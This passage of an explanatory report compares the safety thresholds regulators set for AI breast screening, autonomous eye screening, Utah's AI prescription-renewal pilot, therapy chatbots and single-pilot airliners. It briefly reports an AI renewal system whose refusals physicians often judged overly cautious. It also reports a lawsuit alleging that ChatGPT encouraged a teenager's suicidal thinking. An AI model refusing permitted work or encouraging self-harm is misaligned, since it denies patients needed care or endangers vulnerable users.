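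EDITH sets a different threshold for each outcome. AI must be superior at finding cancer, with at least one more detected per 1,000 women, and non-inferior on recalls, with at most two more per 1,000. MASAI's results would fail both tests if the whole 95% range had to meet the threshold. MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the range runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.3. Recalls rose by 1.5 per 1,000, and the top of that range is about 3.2. EDITH is much larger, so it can measure both outcomes more precisely.

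The extra certainty will take years, because enrolment runs until November 2028 and the final analysis of interval cancers needs about three more years. If AI helps as much in Britain as it did in Sweden, screening will miss about 310 cancers that it would have found with AI among the 220,000 or so women in EDITH's standard group. RAND described the same kind of harm from waiting to deploy driverless cars, but in this trial researchers also learn something from the women screened without AI.

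### Why "not worse" is accepted here

Much of the contrast with cars comes from comparing different people. Members of the public asked for cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, whereas researchers chose MASAI's margin and an ethics authority approved the trial. The Swedish public's answers about medical AI were at least as strict as the public's answers about cars. Officials also demand less than the public when they regulate cars. The European Union requires only that an automated vehicle add no risk, although that still rules out a car that might be 20% worse.

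The radiologist's role explains part of that difference. A robotaxi acts alone, while in MASAI a person could overrule the AI on every image. The people at risk are different too. Women who attend screening stand to benefit from it and could refuse to take part in the trial, as 172 of 106,106 did. A road worker can't opt out of robotaxis. (The low refusal rate doesn't show that the others had thought hard about the AI, because the trial did not require written consent.)

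The harm is also harder to see. When a robotaxi hits somebody, there is usually a video and an obvious culprit. A cancer that goes unnoticed after AI-supported reading resembles the 93 that appeared after two radiologists read the images, and often nobody can say whether a second reader would have caught it. This may explain why such errors cause less anger, but it is a poor reason to tolerate more of them.

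The shortage of radiologists is a better reason. If the realistic alternative to AI is a long wait for results, a small risk of additional interval cancers may be worth taking. That argument is strong if radiologists use the time saved to see patients sooner, but much weaker if hospitals employ fewer radiologists instead.

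## Medical AI that acts without a clinician

Some medical software already works without a clinician checking each result. One system decides whether people with diabetes need to see an eye doctor, and Utah is testing another that could eventually renew prescriptions before a physician reviews them. Many of the patients these systems are meant for get little or no care, so it matters a great deal whether a regulator compares the software with a good doctor or with no care.

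### Eye screening and its fixed goals

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks images of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by diabetes that is best treated early. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software checked their quality and then reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy. Certified photographers photographed the same eyes, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded those images by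 majority vote, and their verdict served as the correct answer.

The researchers and the FDA had agreed in advance on goals for sensitivity and specificity. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software found 173 of them. The figures below include a statistical adjustment.

| | Goal | Result | 95% range | Level the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
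| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

The test was easier to pass than the goals suggest, as the last column shows. To rule out a sensitivity of 75%, the software needed to find only about 161 of the 198 patients. To show with the same confidence that its true sensitivity was above 85%, it would have needed to find about 180, which is more than it did. The goals partly reflected how many patients the researchers expected to enrol, and nobody had derived them from how much blindness a given level of accuracy would prevent.

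The software made most of its mistakes in less urgent cases. It missed only one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed that their sight was under threat. It did worse than an almost identical version in a laboratory, where sensitivity was 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to beginners taking the pictures, and partly to a reference standard based on better images than the software received. A regulator who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 cases in every 100, but it missed 13.

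### Why the software did not have to beat a doctor

In its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA does not explain why it accepted fixed goals instead of a head-to-head test against doctors. One likely reason is that eye doctors' performance varies too much to be a reliable benchmark. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% on the same grading scale. At those rates, ophthalmologists would miss 27 to 67 of every 100 cases among the trial's patients, and the software would be about two to five times as safe. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but it suggests that matching the average ophthalmologist could have been easier than meeting the 85% goal.

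A fixed goal also avoids the need to choose which doctor to compare the system with. Its weakness is that somebody has to pick the number. When the FDA cleared a rival system in 2022, the goals were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. These goals allowed the rival to miss more disease than IDx-DR's did, but required it to send fewer healthy people to a specialist. It met both, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%.

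The FDA considered the remaining risk acceptable because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a patient whose disease the software misses can be tested again. A second test probably helps less than it would if errors were independent, in which case two tests that each miss 13% of cases would together miss fewer than 2%. In a separate study, researchers put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times, and 23 got the same answer every time. Retesting the same eye may therefore repeat the same mistake until the disease gets worse and becomes easier to detect.

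The FDA also expected eye doctors to catch some of the missed patients at their yearly exams. That is a weak safeguard, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended, and an all-clear from the software could lead more patients to skip theirs. An eye doctor might also notice other diseases. In the trial, the software did not flag six patients with a possible sign of glaucoma, about two of whom probably had it. The FDA requires a warning that the software is not a test for any other disease.

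### What happened after authorisation

The low rate of eye exams is also the best argument for the software. Suppose 50 of 100 people with retinopathy see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases. About 37 of the 100 then learn that they have the disease. If all 100 take the software's test at their ordinary clinic, about 87 learn that they have it.

There is good evidence that many more people get tested when the test is done on the spot. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in ACCESS, a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, 100% of those offered an autonomous AI eye exam completed one, compared with 22% of those given a referral and some education. But only 16 of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye doctor, so software that removes a shortage of screening can still leave a shortage of treatment.

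Evidence on accuracy has also grown, though much of it concerns other products. EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.7% for retinopathy that needs a referral, over 30,405 screening episodes in England. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS. IDx paid for the trial of its own product, IDx-DR, but an outside firm kept the software locked and withheld the results from the company until the trial ended.

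IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker says more than 1,000 clinics have it. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker also accepts liability by contract, which is unusual.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Prescription renewals have no comparable set of goals. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not allow an AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements for the company Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah announced the Doctronic pilot on January 6, 2026.

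The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, all the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and any change in the patient's health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if everything fits the guidelines, and otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

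The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. State officials later said the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the same officials said kidney tests are relevant to renewing it.

Human review decreases in three stages:

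| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

(In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the second stage is described as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check.)

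These numbers are small for a task in which serious mistakes should be rare. If 250 patients each had one renewal and none was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%, by the same 3/*n* rule used for miles without a death. If none was dangerous across all 1,250 patients, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one in 400. In the third stage, a physician would see at most a tenth of any dangerous renewals. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that designs like this let human review become "episodic rather than continuous".

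### What agreement with doctors can show

Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Utah officials say this analysis helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). But the analysis did not cover renewals, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the consultations.

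The first figures for renewals came out in May 2026 and were lower. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing about 720. The first physician would question about 65 of those recommendations, and about 22 would still lack a physician's support after the second review. The AI would decline to renew the other 280, and physicians would consider about 87 of those refusals overly cautious.

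The 97% figure makes the system look slightly better than it is, because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first disagreed with the AI. If the second physician had also reviewed the renewals the first approved, they would probably have questioned some. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review.

A bigger problem is that nobody has reported how often physicians would agree with each other's renewals. If two physicians reviewing ordinary requests agree 91% of the time, the AI may be as good as they are, but if they agree 99% of the time, it is clearly worse. Even a high agreement rate wouldn't show that the AI is safe, because one dangerous renewal matters more than 20 disputes over paperwork. The American College of Physicians warned in a letter about the pilot that agreement rates alone do not establish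 that the tool is safe to use independently.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that officials knew of no serious safety incident, and that none of the reported disagreements carried more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

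Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, because physicians found some refusals too cautious. This would help patients who need their medicine, but the system could also approve more renewals that a physician would have refused. The figures from the first five months would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use.

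### The dispute over the pilot

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps refilling a drug without being assessed may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer for the first stage, but it does not help justify the third. Officials also said they could change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet "safety benchmarks". The agreement names measures, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no required level for any of them. It lets the state end the pilot at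 any time and for any reason, but Utah has published no rule for deciding when to do so.

Critics also wanted the AI to have each patient's full medical record, which might show a recent blood test or a new diagnosis. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office replied that this would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of renewing a prescription don't meet. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve a queue of requests with little individual review. In most states, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, and Utah lets pharmacists provide up to a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed.

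This is a fair point about human practice, but the comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it appears, because an emergency refill covers a gap until the patient can reach a doctor, whereas Doctronic's service can replace that contact. The office concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and that a full record matters most in long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but not refuse those who decline.

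The memo also proposed tighter rules for some drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. Patients taking certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. All these drugs were on the list the state had approved, so the changes suggest that the board's complaint had some merit.

Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, but its terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Insurance is of little use to an injured patient if the contract stops them from claiming. The office wanted the malpractice disclaimer removed and the cap lifted for renewals.

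In August, seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, and the state and the medical board had set up a joint working group. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the involvement of two large health systems. Utah is therefore extending the approach to other companies before its first pilot has produced evidence about AI renewals without prior human approval.

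### Therapy chatbots and the choice of comparator

Therapy is the least settled of the three uses. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat mental illness. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

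Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points after eight weeks. The waiting-list group had no access to the chatbot but still improved more than half as much as the Therabot group by week eight. The 3.7-point difference between the groups is therefore the better estimate of what Therabot added, and it is still a substantial benefit.

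But that estimate applies only to people who would otherwise have had no treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary chatbot would have lowered scores by 6 points over the eight weeks and a trained therapist by 10. Therabot would then be 3.7 points better than waiting, 1.9 better than the ordinary chatbot and 2.1 worse than the therapist. Someone could truthfully call it effective, slightly useful or inferior, depending on what they compared it with.

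Comparing a treatment with a waiting list may also make the treatment look better than it is. People who know they will soon get the chatbot may put off looking for other help, and people who know they are using it may report feeling better because they expect to. Giving the comparison group a general-purpose chatbot would reduce both problems. It would also be more realistic, since people already discuss their troubles with these chatbots.

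The trial was too small to reveal much about rare harms. A serious harm that affects one user in 1,000 would have had only about a 10% chance of occurring even once among the 106 people assigned to Therabot. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the results don't show how safe the chatbot would be on its own.

Concern about such harms comes mostly from general-purpose chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies responsibility. A lawsuit can't establish how common such harm is, and among hundreds of millions of users some would die by suicide even without using a chatbot. But a conversation record, like a crash recording, can reveal a dangerous fault before anyone knows how common it is.

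In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss how the agency should assess mental health devices based on generative AI. The FDA had not authorised any by then. Illinois had already taken a much stricter approach with an August 2025 act, which the law firm Hooper Lundy describes as one of the first to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making. Therapists there may still use AI for administrative work.

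The Illinois ban has no safety threshold, so a chatbot that outperformed licensed therapists in a large trial would still be illegal as a therapist. The ban protects people from products that companies sell as therapy without good evidence. However, it also keeps chatbots that researchers have tested off the market, and it may push some people towards general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested as a treatment.

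### The five choices compared

| Choice | Eye screening | Prescription renewal in Utah | Therapy chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | None; expert readers supply the correct answer | Physicians reviewing the same requests | No treatment in the Therabot trial; a licensed therapist in Illinois |
| Outcome measure | Missed disease and needless referrals | Agreement with physicians, and reported harm | Symptoms reported by patients |
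| Margin | Goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | No published figure | Any reliable improvement in the trial; none would be enough in Illinois |
| Standard of proof | 95% confidence of exceeding 75% and 77.5% | Officials' judgment that the system is consistently safe | Statistical significance in the trial; not yet settled by the FDA |
| Withdrawal rule | A new FDA review if the software changes significantly | The state can cancel at any time | A ban from the start in Illinois |

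The eye-screening threshold is the clearest partly because the task is the easiest to check. Experts can examine the same eye and say whether the software was right. To judge whether a prescription renewal was wise or a conversation helped, regulators have to follow patients for longer or rely on doctors' opinions.

### Whether scarce care justifies a lower bar

Supporters of all three systems argue that people can't get enough care from humans. The Utah memo cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and another that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions. That would be 37,500 deaths, but his examples of friction include being unable to afford the medicine, which faster renewals don't fix.

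The argument is sound as far as it goes. If a share *u* of patients get an exam that finds a share *c* of disease, then software that everyone uses will find more disease overall whenever its sensitivity is above

*u* × *c*

If half of patients are examined and the exams find 73% of their disease, about 37% of all disease is found. Software with a sensitivity of 40% would pass, although it would miss six cases in ten. It would help people who previously had no exam but harm those who used it in place of a better one.

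So a regulator should compare an AI system with no care only for people who would otherwise have had none. Utah's pilot doesn't make that distinction. The 22% without a provider are the strongest reason for the pilot, but the other 78% can use it too, and for them the right comparison is with a renewal by their own doctor. The state could ask each user whether they have a doctor and report the results for the two groups separately.

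Opponents reply that a lower bar gives poorer patients worse treatment, while richer ones continue to see doctors. This objection largely doesn't apply to IDx-DR, because its sensitivity seems to be at least as good as an ophthalmologist's, but it may apply to cheaper versions. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor that works with a less expensive handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. More clinics could afford this version, probably those with poorer patients. It needs to meet its own threshold, because the original trial didn't measure how many cases are missed with the smaller picture.

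Where the software is worse than a doctor, banning it helps poorer patients only if they then get something better, and a ban usually would not produce more doctors. But the shortage also depends on how many clinicians health systems choose to hire, and a system that can meet its obligations with cheap software has less reason to hire them. The lack of care that justified the software could then become permanent. Granting permission for a limited time partly addresses this risk. Utah's agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, so officials will have to decide again whether the pilot is still worthwhile.

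Care from an AI can also be worse than no care if it keeps a patient from seeing a clinician. A patient who runs out of blood thinners and can't renew them online may go to a clinic, where a doctor notices internal bleeding. A depressed person who finds a chatbot comforting may stop looking for a therapist. Therabot's trial provides some evidence against the second worry, at least over eight weeks. For prescription renewals, Utah would have to compare the health of patients who use the service with that of similar patients who don't, because the rate at which physicians agree with the AI doesn't show whether patients are better off.

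## Airliners: whether automation can replace the second pilot

Manufacturers that want airliners to fly with fewer than two pilots have to show that flights would be just as safe, because passengers already have two. Supporters of medical AI, by contrast, can point to patients who would otherwise see no doctor. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in June 2025 that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits.

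The proposal has two steps. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. In "single-pilot operations", which might follow, one pilot would fly the whole route. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet, or in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), produced mostly by researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, reports the manufacturers' view that automation is already good enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. Pilots already do this for short periods under a practice called controlled rest, in which the other pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and should then spend 20 minutes recovering before taking the controls. The new proposal would extend the time alone to as much as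 150 minutes.

EASA used today's two-pilot crew as its baseline, and FlightGlobal reported when the project began that the agency insisted on an equivalent level of safety. But on the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two stay at the controls. Rutten and colleagues found new costs and no expected savings, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' hours would not change. The savings would come from flying long routes with two pilots instead of three, and the fair baseline would then be the three-pilot crew.

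### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation does have a numerical safety target, but it is for equipment. European certification rules for large aircraft sort failures by how bad their effects would be, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be:

| Effect of the failure | Required likelihood | Average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 |
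| Hazardous | Extremely remote | Between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

Regulators derived the limit of one failure per billion flight hours from past accidents. Large aircraft once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one every 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

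The target therefore limits only one kind of failure, which is part of the total risk. It doesn't limit how often airliners may crash or how often pilots may fail. The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe. This requirement was not written for people, although the collapse of a lone pilot would also be a single failure.

Pilots do affect the equipment figures indirectly. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers usually assume the crew will recognise a failure, understand it and have time to respond. A fault may count as major rather than catastrophic because a competent pilot is there to deal with it. If that pilot is unconscious, the same fault could be much worse, although it is no more likely to occur.

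The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends a "1% rule", under which a pilot's risk of medical incapacitation should be no more than 1% a year, or about 1.1 per million hours. The rule assumes that a second pilot reduces the danger by a factor of 1,000, to about one per billion hours, which is the same as the equipment target. But Rutten and colleagues say the second pilot's effect is hard to quantify, because nobody has good data on how often pilots become incapacitated. Accident statistics also omit the cases in which the second pilot took over successfully.

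If the equipment target is applied to a machine that monitors the pilot, how reliable the machine must be depends on which events the regulator counts. Rutten and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as major, so it may happen at most about once in 100,000 hours. They estimate that pilots aged 55 to 64 become suddenly and completely incapacitated at most about once in a million hours. If the target covered only those cases, a detector that never worked would meet it. But pilots in a survey for the study reported taking over from a subtly incapacitated colleague about once every 1,667 hours. At that rate, the detector would have to catch more than 98% of cases.

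Machine learning adds another difficulty because a system can make mistakes even when nothing is broken. A camera system trained to recognise drowsiness can miss a tired pilot in sunglasses. Its error rate depends on how well the training data match real cockpits, as well as on how often parts break. EASA's first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, cover how developers build and train a system and how people use it. They apply to AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA has left more autonomous systems for later.

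### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

The survey had 6,300 usable responses from European pilots. On average, they reported taking control because of a colleague's total incapacitation about once every 10,000 flight hours, or 100 times per million hours. An earlier study of medical records had found 0.45 incapacitations per million hours, less than 1/200 of the survey's figure. Some pilots probably counted a colleague who had fallen asleep, since fatigue was the problem they mentioned most. Pilots who had seen an incapacitation may also have been more willing to respond, and a few who reported extremely high rates could have raised the average. It is therefore uncertain how often pilots are incapacitated and how many flights the second pilot saves.

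In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and four minutes in the slowest case. Rutten and colleagues want a monitoring system to do about as well. They looked at heart-rate sensors, eye trackers and brain electrodes, and found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A human colleague can notice sweating, pale skin or an odd remark, and then ask a question.

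Boeing already has a system that raises an alert when a pilot has not touched certain switches for a set time. It is less useful in cruise, when a healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, five times the 90 seconds in the simulator. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all.

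Human pilots are also an imperfect safeguard. Many pilots surveyed had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. A loss of cabin pressure can disable both pilots, as happened on a Helios Airways flight in 2005. A second pilot can help prevent a deliberate crash only if they are in the cockpit. The Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015 was alone in the cockpit.

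### Flying alone in the simulator

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger became seriously ill. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. One pilot left the simulator before each emergency began and returned when the remaining pilot called for help. To imitate grogginess after sleep, the returning pilot was supposed to do nothing but catch up on the situation until 15 minutes after the call.

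The lone pilots rated how mentally demanding the work was on a scale from 0 to 10. The median was 3 for the sick passenger and 7.9 for the hydraulic failures. Two pilots rated the hydraulic failures 10, while two others rated them 0. Several said that the A350's automation had made the job manageable and that an older aircraft would have been much harder to fly alone.

Lone pilots also made mistakes that a colleague might catch. One headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong winds had closed the airport, and realised this only when explaining the plan to the returning captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed because an automatic alarm sounded. Rutten and colleagues say, however, that current technology can't check every decision a pilot makes.

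In 11 of the 18 runs, the returning pilot broke the 15-minute rule and began to help, so the lone pilots' ratings may understate how hard it is to cope alone for that long. Pilots who break the rule in a simulator are also unlikely to follow it in a real emergency, and people who have just woken up tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

In a second experiment, described in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) let the resting pilot actually sleep. They had planned to test ten crews twice each, but recruited only five and tested each once. Four of the five lone pilots reported high fatigue. Being alone was not the only reason, because the participants had arrived at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep and could not drink coffee during the flight.

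In three of the crews, the lone pilot had to wake the other early, and an engine caught fire a few minutes later. These crews pressed the fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, against 0.9 for the two crews whose resting pilot had been awake for about an hour. They released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, against 1.8. These small differences are reassuring, but one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, and the captain had to do both jobs. None of the pilots whose sleep was recorded was woken from deep sleep, and those who are might be groggier. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes.

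The researchers could identify hazards and see how pilots dealt with them. But neither experiment included a crew with both pilots on duty throughout, which was the comparison EASA had chosen, so the researchers could not measure how much worse a lone pilot did than such a crew.

Some hazards were clear without simulator tests. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in for up to 150 minutes, but healthy pilots use the toilet slightly more often than once every 150 minutes on average. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would typically have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask before becoming unable to act usefully.

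### EASA's decision and the dispute

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety, mainly because of incapacitation, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checking. They did not establish how much more dangerous the flights would be. They could not assess some of the equipment meant to replace the second pilot because manufacturers had not given them details of the systems under development.

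EASA was still right to put the burden of proof on the manufacturers, who know most about their own designs and stand to gain from selling them. Its threshold clearly allows no increase in risk, but is otherwise vague because EASA has not specified a single outcome measure or a level of confidence. It has not needed a rule for withdrawing approval, because it has not allowed the flights.

In January 2025, before the final report, EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. The agency is now concentrating on advanced equipment for two-pilot cockpits, and might reconsider smaller crews later if that equipment proves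 effective.

Pilots' unions want the idea dropped. The international federation IFALPA argues that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for the loss of one, and it doubts that the new threats "could ever be effectively addressed and managed". The unions have jobs to protect, but people outside them share some of their concerns. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a medical journal article that an American pilots' union reprinted, also says that the technology for detecting pilot incapacitation is missing or not reliable enough. But IFALPA's claim goes further than the evidence, because the study covered current cockpits and can't show what future ones could do.

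In *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), AFM attributes the pause to strong union opposition as well as safety concerns, and expects Airbus to continue its research. EASA bases its own explanation on the study's findings.

### Why equal safety is so hard to prove

Airliners crash so rarely that even a serious deterioration in safety could go unnoticed for a long time, whereas Waymo could show a large improvement in injury crashes within a few years because human drivers crash so often.

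Suppose two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident every 10 million flight hours, an invented but plausible rate. By the 3/*n* rule, a reduced-crew fleet would have to fly 30 million hours without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A thousand aircraft, each flying 5,000 hours a year, would take six years to do this.

If the test requires 95% confidence that the new fleet is no less safe than today's, with no margin, a fleet exactly as safe as today's will pass only about 5% of the time, however much data is collected. In practice, the new fleet would have to be safer. The Swedish breast-screening trial avoided this problem by allowing up to 20% more interval cancers. Few passengers would welcome the same margin for fatal accidents, and even with it, an equally safe fleet would need about 800 million flight hours for an even chance of passing, which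 would take the thousand aircraft 160 years.

A problem limited to cruise would also be hard to detect from total accidents. If a tenth of fatal accidents began in cruise, and having one pilot fly alone during that phase doubled those, total fatal accidents would rise by only 10%.

Regulators could count events more common than crashes, such as missed radio calls and wrong altitudes, or measure how long it takes to notice a drowsy pilot. These measures would reveal differences much sooner, but nobody knows how many missed radio calls are as bad as one crash.

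EASA's researchers instead went through the second pilot's tasks and asked what would replace each one. This test doesn't require anyone to wait for accidents, but it can be stricter than requiring equal safety overall. If a long nap made pilots much more alert for landing, it might prevent more accidents than flying alone caused, but the system would still fail the test without a good incapacitation detector. Whether naps would help that much is unknown. Two pilots in the A320 experiment slept for 99 minutes on average, and only one of them was clearly less tired than the captain afterwards.

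Testing new equipment in two-pilot cockpits should provide some of the missing evidence. Airlines could record how often a monitor detects a drowsy pilot before the other pilot does, and how often it misses one, while the other pilot is still there to help. They would learn much less about how a pilot copes after two hours alone. They could study that on real flights by keeping an extra pilot awake outside the cockpit, but they would save nothing on crew costs until the trial ended.
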